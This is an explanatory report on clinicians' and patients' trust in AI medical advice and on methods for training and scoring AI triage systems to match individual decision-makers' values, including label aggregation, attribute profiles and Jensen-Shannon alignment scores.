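The radiologists in this experiment gave the AI too little weight on average, but other experiments seem to show clinicians giving it too much. Dratsch and colleagues, whose study *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The readers believed that they were seeing suggestions from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and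 45.5%. (The correct answer here was a category on a standard rating scale, not whether the patient turned out to have cancer.)

These large falls come from comparing how readers did with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the same readers would have done with none. Many researchers would call the falls automation bias, the over-reliance on machines that Kahn and colleagues looked for in cadets, but people can do badly on wrong advice even if following the advice is a good policy. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone, a system is right 90% of the time, and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong. If she always follows it, she will be right 90% of the time. She will also be wrong every time the system is, so her accuracy in an experiment that looked only at those cases would be zero.

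In the mammogram study, a reader who copied every AI suggestion in the last 40 cases would have been right on 28 of them, or 70%. The reported rates imply that the very experienced readers were right on about 71%, roughly the same as if they had copied everything, and the inexperienced readers on about 62%. The inexperienced readers did worse than copying would have done because they also rejected some of the good suggestions, so too much trust in the AI does not seem to fully explain their problem.

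Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a randomised trial to measure automation bias in physicians who use ChatGPT for diagnosis. According to the abstract of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial compares physicians who receive some erroneous recommendations with physicians who receive error-free ones. All of them have training in AI and can choose whether to use the model. This design can isolate the effect of the errors, but it can't show whether the physicians would do better without AI.

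Planting wrong advice also only works for questions with a right answer. A researcher can plant a wrong diagnosis, but if treating either of two casualties would save the same expected number of lives, there is no wrong choice to plant. She could falsify the facts behind the recommendation, for example by making the system show a 0.6 chance of survival for one casualty instead of 0.3. That would be a useful test of whether medics check the system's forecasts, but it would not test whether they defer too much to its priorities.

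Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to a language model and conventional resources, and others conventional resources only. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases, and the researchers scored their diagnoses, reasoning and next steps against a standard rubric. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

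That trial used GPT-4, which is now an old model. The effect of such help probably depends on who receives it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from newer models improved less experienced physicians' performance but not specialists'. Biased responses from the models removed much of the benefit. Jackson and colleagues found a similar but weaker tendency in their review. Six studies found that AI helped non-experts more, two that it helped experts more, and nine that it helped both about equally. People with the experience to make contested decisions may therefore gain least from AI forecasts.

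### Sicker patients and broken guidelines

Clinicians say they trust AI less when the patient is in more danger. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at one US health system. Of these, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, 47% for deteriorating patients and 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. Strong distrust rose from 2% for stable patients to 12% for critically ill patients.

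The survey asked about hypothetical situations, so there was no correct answer and no actual AI to assess. It also doesn't establish why trust fell, because critically ill patients differ from stable ones in several ways. Mistakes do more harm, forecasts are harder, and colleagues are more likely to disagree about how far to go with treatment. Trust was also 44% for emergency patients whose problem nobody had yet identified, some of whom presumably turn out to have nothing serious. This suggests that uncertainty may reduce clinicians' trust as much as danger does. The sample was small and self-selected, but the comparison is reasonably good because the same people answered about every kind of patient.

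Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a contested decision in *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*. They gave each of 68 clinicians in Germany one of three written cases, based on the clinician's day of birth. In the first, an AI in intensive care recommended a treatment that departed from clinical guidelines. In the second, an emergency team had to triage quickly while the AI and the clinicians disagreed. In the third, an AI recommended a personalised cancer treatment outside the guidelines, and a doctor and patient had to decide together.

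The clinicians rated statements about the AI but made no treatment decisions, so the study shows their attitudes toward following such advice rather than how they would have acted. On average, they rated the AI's trustworthiness at 3.22 on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the cases. They tended to agree that they would refuse advice they didn't understand (between 3.57 and 4.00, depending on the case). They tended to disagree with putting trust ahead of explanation, for example by relying on the AI when time is short (between 2.42 and 2.65). This was true even in the triage case, where a patient could die while the clinician waited for an explanation.

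With only 21 to 24 people per case, the study could detect only large differences between the cases. The ratings were also rough, since answers to the three questions on trustworthiness were not very consistent. A departure from guidelines is a contested decision only if competent doctors would also reject the guideline for that patient. If the guideline is good, the AI is probably making a mistake, and the clinician who rejects its advice is right.

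Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, interviewed 14 professionals and 12 patients in Swedish primary care who had used an AI triage system. The system questions patients in an automated chat, then sends staff a report on symptoms, urgency and possible diagnoses. Both groups' trust depended partly on whether the system fitted with clinical expertise, such as by working from the most urgent possibilities to the least. The professionals also compared it with what they knew from experience. This is some reason to expect clinicians to trust a system whose reasoning resembles their own. But the interviews did not test whether the system's assessments were correct, and a system can match an experienced nurse's habits even when those habits are bad.

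### What patients do

A disagreement between a doctor and an AI also affects the patient, who usually can't judge which of them is right. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a scan for lung cancer. Each assessment described either a 7 mm nodule with a 1–2% risk of cancer and advised another scan in six months, or a 9 mm nodule with a 5–15% risk and advised more imaging immediately. The researchers randomly varied who gave which assessment. Participants then rated their agreement with the radiologist from 1 to 6 and chose a test.

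| Recommendations | Average agreement with the radiologist | Chose the test the radiologist recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist only: wait six months | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| Radiologist and AI: wait six months | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Radiologist: more imaging now. AI: wait | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| Radiologist: wait. AI: more imaging now | 4.01 | 47.9% |

When the AI recommended more imaging than the radiologist did, 52% of people chose immediate imaging, compared with 37% when the radiologist advised waiting and there was no AI. They also rated the radiologist as a worse provider. Madanay and colleagues suggest that radiologists may not face the same penalty for recommending more imaging than the AI. That is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it because no group saw a radiologist recommend immediate imaging without an AI. People may like that recommendation in general, and without that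 group, the experiment can't show whether the AI's disagreement reduced their support for it.

Patients' general preferences about medicine also mattered. Madanay and colleagues asked participants whether they prefer to do everything possible or only what is necessary. Compared with people in the middle, those who wanted more medicine agreed more with the radiologist who recommended more than the AI did (by 0.82 points) and less with the one who recommended less (by 0.47 points). Those who wanted less medicine agreed less with the radiologist who recommended more (by 0.43 points), but did not agree significantly more with the one who recommended less.

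The scenario did not reveal whether the patient had cancer, so nobody could grade these choices. The AI and the radiologist gave different sizes for the nodule, a factual dispute that a better measurement could have settled. But no measurement could settle how large a risk of cancer justifies immediate imaging, and on that question patients seem to have judged the expert partly by whether the recommendation suited them. That part of the result probably does apply to contested decisions. The evidence would be clearer if the AI and the radiologist had agreed on the size and the risk and still recommended different tests.

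When patients choose between AI systems, they care most about how well the system performs. For *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,000 US adults. Each participant considered 12 imaginary medical visits, presented in pairs, which varied in the AI's performance, the presence of a clinician, official approval and the quality of the data behind the system. According to Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?*, published by the University of Michigan, describing the AI as at least as good as a specialist made people up to 32.5% more likely to choose a visit. The presence of a clinician made them 18.4% more likely to do so. Official approval and local certification also made people more likely to choose a visit.

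People may be more cautious about AI when a case is difficult. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 62.8% of 524 US adults said that in complex cases they would most trust a physician who made the diagnosis without AI. Another 26.7% chose a physician who made the diagnosis and then consulted AI, and 7.8% chose an AI diagnosis that a physician then checked. This is consistent with Bracic and colleagues' findings, because their participants chose between visits that all involved AI and learned how good each system was.

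Both surveys asked about diagnosis, so participants could assume that a correct answer existed even though the researchers didn't supply one. When a decision has no single right answer, patients could not judge a system by how often it chooses correctly, and if no clinician were involved, they would have none to reassure them either. They would have to rely on approval and certification, and a regulator could more easily certify a triage system's survival forecasts than the way it prioritizes patients.

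## How does training for a correct answer differ from matching a person's judgement?

A system trained for correct answers gives everyone the same output for the same case, while one trained to match each person's judgement may choose casualty A for one medic and casualty B for another, and count as successful both times. Researchers can measure how often the second system agrees with each medic, but agreement doesn't show that its choices are right.

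### The two objectives

Let x stand for a case, meaning everything the system knows about the two casualties. In ordinary training, engineers attach one label y to each case and look for a function f that makes the total error as small as possible:

minimise the sum, over all cases i, of loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss is a penalty, such as 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. To match people instead, engineers record who made each choice and tell the system which person u it is deciding for:

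minimise the sum, over all cases i and people u, of loss(f(xᵢ, u), yᵢᵤ)

Here yᵢᵤ is what person u chose in case i. The formula has no term for a right answer. If two medics choose differently in the same case, f(x, u) can predict both choices, but f(x) gives only one output and must be wrong about at least one of them.

Alice Leung, who leads Raytheon BBN's work on In the Moment, makes the same contrast in an article published by Seawaves. She distinguishes the programme from training an AI on labelled X-rays to find tumours.

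A system that learns only from a medic's choices will tend to copy her mistakes about the facts along with her priorities. It would be safer to train its survival forecasts against real outcomes and match only her way of ranking those outcomes.

### Majority labels and soft labels

Suppose 100 medics must choose between the same two casualties, A and B, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. The usual practice is to label A as the correct answer. A system trained on that label always chooses A, so it scores 100% against the majority label but agrees with only 60% of the medics.

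Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) report in *Jury Learning* that performance at detecting toxic online comments falls from 0.95 to 0.73 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) when researchers properly account for the labels of non-majority groups. Keeping everyone's answers in the training data doesn't solve this problem, because a system that gives everyone the same output makes the fewest errors by matching the largest group's answers.

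Some methods also estimate how reliable each annotator (a person who labels data) is. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, traces these methods to Dawid and Skene (1979). Dawid and Skene assumed that every case has one hidden true label, and they estimated the labels and the annotators' error rates together. This makes sense if the medics disagree because some of them lack facts. But if they disagree about values, the method still treats the 40 who chose B as mistaken.

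Soft labels preserve the disagreement. A soft label is a set of proportions, here 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which the system learns to predict. A medic might well want to know that her colleagues are split, but the proportions are less helpful when the system has to act. If it chooses at random, picking A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it reproduces the experts' distribution but agrees with a randomly chosen medic only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Always choosing A would raise that to 60%. Gordon and colleagues also object that proportions don't show who disagrees or why.

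Some of the 60/40 split may also come from individual medics being inconsistent, which we can't detect with only one answer from each. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) presents a statistical framework that separates an item's difficulty from each annotator's stable tendencies. In its case study, stable tendencies and consistent patterns of agreement between annotators explained the disagreement better than random noise did.

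Training on soft labels can also make a system worse at easy cases. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested this on Arabic comments that annotators had checked for sexism. Predictions matched the annotators better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones, and the systems marked more comments as contested than the annotators had. That could be a bad tradeoff in triage, where a system might give an uncertain answer about a casualty whom every medic would treat first.

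### Predicting a particular person

A personalised system that predicts each medic's choice correctly 85% of the time would agree with the medics more often than the majority-trained system, which agrees with them 60% of the time. The improvement is this large only because the medics are so divided. If 90% of them had chosen A, a system that always chose A would agree with them 90% of the time, and the personalised system would be slightly worse.

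In practice the improvement varies a lot. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted soft labels, individual annotators' answers or both. In one dataset, 506 annotators labelled irony in short online exchanges. The best team got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, against 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most frequent label, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. In another dataset, where four annotators judged whether one statement followed from another in 500 items, the best error rate was 12.4%, against 34.5% for the baseline.

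The smaller group gave the systems more answers per person to learn from, which probably helped. But the leading teams on that dataset also used the annotators' written explanations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more answers per person. The competition also tested predictions only for annotators whose earlier answers were in the training data, so its results don't show how well a system would predict the answers of a medic it has no record of.

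Modelling individuals seems to help even when the aim is to predict the group's answers. The top three teams overall produced their soft labels by predicting individual answers and combining them. One of these teams, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), gave a language model examples of each annotator's past answers (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*).

But a separate model for each person is expensive, and some people provide very little data. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) mentions a dataset in which annotators labelled from 3 to 4,800 items, and it addresses the problem by grouping annotators who tend to agree with one another. Xu and Jurgens report that the most successful methods use "partial pooling", which lets a system learn about one person partly from others. If a new medic had given only three answers, such a system would predict her choices mostly from her colleagues' choices, and it would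 give more weight to her own as it collected more of them.

Jury learning uses predictions about individuals to reach a single decision for a group. A developer specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six men and six women, and the system repeatedly draws matching jurors from the dataset's annotators, predicts how each would rate the item and combines the ratings. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for detecting toxic comments. The moderators' juries included far more non-white and non-binary people than the dataset's annotators did, and using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The average error in predicting individual jurors' ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

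A triage jury drawn in proportion from the 100 medics would usually choose A, as the majority does. If a commander gave most of the seats to medics who favour the surest survivor, the jury would choose B. Jury learning therefore forces someone to choose whose views count and lets other people see that choice, but it doesn't settle which answer is right.

### Attribute profiles

An attribute profile describes a way of deciding rather than a particular person. The system becomes f(x, a), where a might be high risk aversion or a strong tendency to put the worst-off first. One profile can serve everyone who fits it, but people with the same profile don't always make the same choices.

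Suppose 50 of the 100 medics have a strong tendency to put the worst-off first, and 44 of them choose A. Of the other 50, 16 choose A, which gives the same total of 60. A system that chooses A for the first 50 medics and B for the rest agrees with 44 + 34 = 78 of them, compared with 60 for the majority label. It still gets 22 medics wrong because something other than this attribute drove their choices.

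How much a profile misses depends on what it contains. *Who and What?* (2026) found that labels may differ more because of how individuals respond to certain items than because of annotator characteristics alone. Demographic characteristics seem especially weak predictors. According to Xu and Jurgens, earlier work found that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background. This favours profiles built from attributes like risk aversion over those built from age or nationality, though judging an offensive comment is very different from triage.

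A profile also gives researchers something like a correct answer again. For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu, Ray and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios and labelled the options as showing a high or low level of an attribute such as fairness. They counted a system's choice as correct if it matched the target level. A high-fairness label marks the option a fair-minded medic would choose, but doesn't establish that anyone ought to choose it.

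Under this scoring, a system with no target can't do well for everyone, because every choice that suits one target fails the opposite one. One untargeted model in the study, Falcon 7B, matched the high level 60.6% of the time and the low level the remaining 39.4%.

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, represent each attribute as a probability distribution instead of a fixed level such as "high" or "low", because a person may express it more strongly in some situations than in others. They score a system by how far its distribution differs from the person's, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. But two decision-makers with the same distribution can still disagree on individual cases. If a medic puts the worst-off patients first in half of her cases and a system does so only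 in the other half, they have the same overall tendency but disagree in every case.

### The limit set by human inconsistency

People don't always give the same answer to the same case. Suppose a medic choosing between two options picks her usual one 80% of the time and departs from it at random. If she sees the same case twice, her answers match when she picks her usual option both times or the other option both times, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. A system that always gives her usual option agrees with her 80% of the time, so it predicts her answer better than her own earlier answer does.

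No system can agree with her more than 80% of the time unless it can predict when she will depart from her usual choice. Similarly, a system could agree with the 100 medics 85% of the time only if they are, on average, at least that consistent or their lapses are predictable. A system might learn, for example, that one medic chooses differently at the end of a night shift. Copying this pattern would raise its agreement with her, but she probably wouldn't want the system to copy it.

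Real people show a similar pattern. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked members of the public which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Their larger study analysed answers from 52 people, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On two contested cases, the answers split 63% to 37% and 53% to 47%, while individuals chose the patient they usually favoured about 86% of the time. Someone with exactly that consistency would give the same answer twice about 76% of the time. Most of the split therefore seems to come from lasting differences between people, though inconsistency clearly adds to it.

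Participants were most inconsistent when their estimated priorities made the patients nearly equal. They took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so rushing did not seem to be the cause. On cases designed to be easy, their answers were about 99% stable.

In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people changed their answers to repeated kidney cases 6–20% of the time on average. Less consistent people were harder to predict. One type of model, trained separately on each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Models trained on one person's data also had lower error rates than a language model trained on everyone's. This is some evidence that personalisation helps, but the comparison doesn't isolate its benefit because the language model was also a different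 type of model.

Some changes in a person's judgements come from reflection rather than noise. In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their reasoning, including two who did so about whether a patient's dependants should count. A system that gave such a person's usual answer would repeat a view she had abandoned on reflection. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither. They think a person's choices alone are often not enough to decide this, because they don't show why the person's preference changed.

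### When a model beats the person it copies

Psychologists have found that a model of a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had used a personality test to distinguish psychotic patients from neurotic ones. The method is to fit an equation that predicts a psychologist's judgements from the test scores, then check both the psychologist's judgements and the equation's predictions against the patients' actual diagnoses. In passages of the paper reprinted by the software vendor Alpha Theory, Goldberg says that simple equations can predict many judges' decisions about as well as the judges' reliability allows. The model was still more accurate than the person when the two were compared on new cases.

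Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, distinguishes "actuarial" models, fitted to outcomes, from "bootstrapping" models, fitted to a human judge's judgements. This is close to the distinction between f(x) and f(x, u). Both types of model predicted outcomes better than human judges did.

The main explanation is that the model removes the judge's inconsistency. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* describes an equation for this. If we leave out any skill that a simple weighted sum can't capture, it is roughly:

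judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

G is how closely the judge's weighting of the evidence resembles the best weighting, Rₑ is how predictable the outcome is from that evidence, and Rₛ is how consistently the judge applies her own weighting. The model of the judge has the same G as she does, but its Rₛ is 1. If G is 0.8, Rₑ is 0.7 and the judge's Rₛ is 0.8, her accuracy, measured as a correlation with the outcome, is about 0.45 and the model's is 0.56.

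G and Rₑ both depend on an outcome that shows who was right. No such outcome exists for the choice between the worst-off casualty and the one most likely to survive, so neither quantity has a value there. Only Rₛ remains, and it shows that a system modelled on a medic is more consistent than she is, but not that it makes better contested decisions.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes limits his claim that fitted models outperform clinical intuition to cases with a numerical criterion to predict, such as graduate students' grades. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) combined the results of many studies and found that models of judges outperformed the judges overall, but were more successful when the criterion was objective than when it was subjective or a test score.

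Dawes gives another reason for caution by claiming, in the subtitle of a 1972 paper, that even "random linear models" are superior. Each piece of evidence must still count in the right direction in these models, but evidently the weights don't have to be the judge's own. Much of the benefit may therefore come from applying any sensible rule consistently. In a contested decision, the medics disagree about the weights themselves.

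### Evaluation without a right answer

Researchers can still check a system's factual claims, such as its survival forecasts. If it gave a group of treated casualties a 30% chance of surviving with treatment, about 30% of them should survive. Forecasts of what would have happened without treatment are harder to check, because nobody observes both outcomes for the same casualty. But these are ordinary measurement problems, and disagreement about values doesn't make them worse.

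Researchers can also test consistency by presenting a case again with the casualties in a different order. Boerstler and colleagues did this with people, randomly switching the patients between left and right. A system that always treats the first casualty on the list would pass a test that repeats the case unchanged but fail this one. Language models need such tests because, as Hu and colleagues note, their outputs can vary from one run to the next. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a system can consistently apply a bad rule.

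Some options are indefensible even when experts disagree about the rest. Boerstler and colleagues included checks in which one patient was described as losing years of life by receiving the kidney, and they excluded the answers from any session with a failed check. A triage test could also include a casualty who is certain to survive without help, to check whether the system treats him while A and B wait.

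Less obvious cases need a way to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 language items, explained their labels and then judged whether their own and each other's explanations were valid. Some disagreement turned out to be error, but an average of 1.50 labels per item remained after annotators checked their own work, and 1.28 remained after their peers checked it. Medics could review triage choices in the same way, though a panel might reject a defensible option because it is unpopular.

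Finally, researchers can test how well a system matches the target person by having it predict her choices in cases it hasn't seen. Suppose all the medics agree on 80 of 100 test cases and split 60/40 on the other 20. A system trained on the majority choice agrees with the average medic on 80 + 12 = 92 cases. A personalised system that gets the easy cases right and 85% of the contested ones agrees with its medic on 80 + 17 = 97. The overall scores are only 5 percentage points apart, but the scores on the contested cases are 25 points apart. Researchers should report the contested cases separately, and compare the result with both the majority choice and how often the person repeats her own choice when she sees a case again.

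These tests can conflict. If a medic often overestimates the benefit of treatment, or sometimes picks an option that none of her colleagues would defend, a system can improve its fidelity by copying her mistakes. The other tests should then take precedence, because she presumably wants the system to share her priorities but not her errors.

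## How can a person's way of deciding be measured?

Researchers in the In the Moment programme measure how a person decides by giving her probes, which are short scenarios with fixed options. They use her choices to build a profile of her decision-maker attributes, then compare the profile with the choices an AI system makes. The profiles usually rest on few answers, and there is little evidence that they stay stable over time or predict what people do outside a test.

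### Choosing the attributes

DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines a key decision-maker attribute as something other than competence and expertise that shapes an expert's difficult decisions, such as her values or how she handles uncertainty. A medic's preference for treating the worst-off is therefore an attribute, while misjudging how fast a casualty is bleeding is not.

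There is no agreed list of attributes. Two years into the programme, DARPA wrote that it still needed "to understand what to align to". The teams have looked for candidates in several ways. Hu and colleagues used earlier research and structured interviews with triage experts about how they decide. Cohn and colleagues gave people psychological questionnaires on traits such as risk aversion, frugality and deference to rules. They intended to check the attributes against the questionnaires, but they report no correlations between the questionnaires and the probes. For an early pilot, described in *An Approach for Visualizing Comparison of Human and AI Decision-Making*, Phillips, Tanaka and Woods chose five attributes by consulting one former Army colonel who had been a NATO surgeon.

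Cohn and colleagues' main experiments used two attributes, value of life and quality of life. Later work used four others, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues define in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*.

| Attribute | What it measures | A choice that suggests a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Value of life | Priority given to saving as many people as possible | Treating several moderately injured patients instead of one severely injured patient |
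| Quality of life | Priority given to survivors' expected functioning | Treating the patient who is likely to return to normal life |
| Merit focus | Priority based on patients' moral responsibility for the situation | Treating the victim of a crash before the driver who caused it |
| Affiliation focus | Priority based on closeness to the medic's own military unit | Treating a soldier from her unit before a stranger |
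| Personal safety | Priority given to her own safety in danger | Waiting for the shooting to stop |
| Search or stay | Priority given to looking for more patients | Leaving a patient to check the next building |

The low end of a scale can be ambiguous. In the pilot, a low score on quality of life meant giving it little weight, but Cohn and colleagues write that a medic with a low score may instead give priority to people with severe impairments. A medic who doesn't care about future functioning should choose the more impaired patient about half the time when everything else is equal, which would put her in the middle of Cohn and colleagues' scale rather than at the low end.

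The names of the attributes have also changed. *ALIGN* (2025) describes an attribute called moral desert, which closely resembles merit focus, and treats favouring members of one's own group as a lack of fairness. "Affiliation focus" is a more neutral name for much the same tendency. The name doesn't affect the measurement, but it might affect whether a commander wants a system to copy the tendency.

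### Writing the probes

A good probe offers options that differ on one attribute and are otherwise as similar as possible. To measure merit focus, for example, a researcher could describe two casualties with the same injuries and chances of survival, one of whom caused the crash.

Cohn and colleagues placed their probes along a fixed series of events facing a combat medic. In one of the ten probes on value of life, the participant saw two casualties and chose one of five courses of action. Participants worked at a computer, under time pressure and with incomplete information. The probes covered only how a person compares plans, not how she notices what is happening or how firmly she carries out the plan.

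Isolating one attribute is hard. The two-casualty case would be a poor probe for value of life, because a medic who cares only about the number of survivors has no reason to prefer A or B. Cohn and colleagues describe high scorers on their probe as favouring survivable cases and low scorers as favouring the most critical. Under that scoring, a medic who chose B in the two-casualty case would get a high score, even though choosing B saves no more lives than choosing A.

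Suppose a researcher breaks the tie by lowering B's chance of surviving without treatment from 0.6 to 0.3. Treating B still saves 0.9 expected lives, while treating A now saves only 0.6. A medic who wants to save the most lives will choose B. A medic who mainly wants to avoid losing both patients may also choose B, because the chance of losing both is 10% if she treats B and 49% if she treats A. Researchers can't tell from one answer which reason she had, so they would need further probes in which the two reasons favour different patients. Hu and colleagues designed their scenarios to test one attribute at a time, but labelled some choices with several attributes.

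Participants can also disagree about the facts. In a trial with 32 people, including military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found that participants often lacked the clarity to apply their strategies confidently. They then added an injury severity score, calculated from each patient's visible vital signs. This was probably an improvement, because two medics who see the same estimate are less likely to choose differently just because one thinks a patient is closer to death. The score may also have led people to think about survival odds when they would otherwise have considered something else.

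### From answers to a profile

Each option on a probe has a value for the attribute, such as 0 for the lowest and 1 for the highest. The simplest profile is the average value of the options a person chooses. If she picks the high option in 9 of 12 probes and the low option in the rest, her score is 0.75.

Cohn and colleagues abandoned single-number targets after a small internal test, the Metrics Refinement Evaluation. The test covered maximization, orthodoxy and sacred values, attributes that the paper does not define. With a single number as the target, alignment scores clustered between about 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1.0, even when the researchers had written the system's decisions to be an ideal match for the target.

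They do not explain the bunching, but comparing individual answers with an average could produce it. Suppose a medic chooses the option worth 0 in half of the probes and the option worth 1 in the other half, so her average is 0.5. A system that copies all her answers is still 0.5 away from her average each time, so it gets 0.5 if the score is 1 minus that distance.

Researchers who use a single number can avoid this problem by counting correct choices instead of measuring distances. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) gives each attribute a target between 0 and 1 and counts a choice as correct if it is the available option closest to that target, so an ideal system can score 100%. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) uses a simpler rule, giving 1 if the system makes the same choice as the target person and 0 if it doesn't. But an average still hides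 how much a person's choices vary. Someone who picks options worth 0 and 1 equally often has the same average as someone who always picks options worth 0.5.

A distribution avoids this by showing how often a person chooses options of each value. Cohn and colleagues estimate it with a method called kernel density estimation. It places a small smooth bump over each of her answers and averages the bumps:

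estimated density at v = (1/n) × sum, over her n answers, of K(v − vᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the value of her i-th answer and K is the shape of the bump. The curve is high where her answers cluster, because the bumps there add up. The width of the bump matters a good deal when there are few answers, since a narrow bump makes the curve follow chance variation in her choices and a wide one makes everybody's curve look much the same.

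The alignment scores covered a wider range when the targets were distributions. That is encouraging, but the wider range is useful only if it reflects real differences between people, since random errors would also spread the scores out.

The larger difficulty is the number of answers needed. Cohn and colleagues' preliminary analyses suggested that an accurate profile takes 30–50 probes per person in each scenario. They used fewer and smoothed the results. In the trial with 32 people, they had about 12 probes per attribute, which they later judged too few for a detailed curve.

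More probes make the measurement more precise. Suppose a medic would choose the high option 70% of the time over an endless series of two-option probes. The typical chance error in her measured share, called the standard error, is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / n, where n is the number of probes. With 12 probes it is about 13 percentage points, so she could easily appear to be at 57% or 83%. With 40 probes it is about 7 points. Smoothing the curve makes it look better without adding any data.

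The next study cut the number of probes in each scenario to six. Cohn and colleagues argue that this was possible because the severity scores made the choices clearer. Clearer choices should make each answer more informative, but with six answers the standard error in this example is about 19 points.

### Comparing two profiles

The formula for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, Cohn and colleagues' measure of mismatch, uses three distributions. Let P be the person's, Q the system's, and M the average of the two. The divergence is:

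JSD(P, Q) = ½ × sum of p × log₂(p/m) + ½ × sum of q × log₂(q/m)

The sums run over the possible choices, and p, q and m are the probabilities of each choice under P, Q and M. The first half measures how far the person's distribution is from the average of the two, and the second half does the same for the system's. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

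The comparison uses the average M because a direct comparison of P with Q, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, divides by q. That makes it infinite if the system never makes a choice that the person sometimes makes. *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (2025) notes that the Jensen-Shannon version is bounded and more stable when a model gives very low probability to something that has high probability in the reference.

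Suppose a medic chooses the high option 80% of the time and the low option 20%, written (0.8, 0.2), while a system chooses (0.3, 0.7). Their average is (0.55, 0.45). The calculation is:

- For the medic: 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.55) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.45) ≈ 0.198
- For the system: 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.55) + 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.45) ≈ 0.184
- The divergence is half of the sum, or about 0.19 bits.

The medic usually chooses the high option and the system usually chooses the low one, even though 0.19 looks small on a scale from 0 to 1. If they answer the same cases, they can agree on at most half of them, because the system picks the high option in only 30% of cases and the medic picks the low option in only 20%.

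An alignment score should be high when two profiles match, so researchers have to turn the divergence upside down. Cohn and colleagues give the score an upper limit of 1.0 but no formula for the conversion. McVay and colleagues define the score only as the relationship between the person's decisions on the attribute assessment and the AI's decisions. The obvious conversion is 1 minus the divergence. Another, which *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses to compare opinions, starts from the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance. The two give very different impressions of the same system, as these calculations for the medic at (0.8, 0.2) show:

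| System's choices | Divergence (bits) | 1 − divergence | 1 − distance | Most cases on which they could agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 90% |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 50% |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 40% |
| (0, 1) | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 20% |

Both conversions rank the systems in the same order, so either can be used to choose the closest match. But a commander can learn little from a score of 0.8 unless she knows which conversion produced it. Under the first, a system with a score of 0.81 could disagree with her in at least half of all cases.

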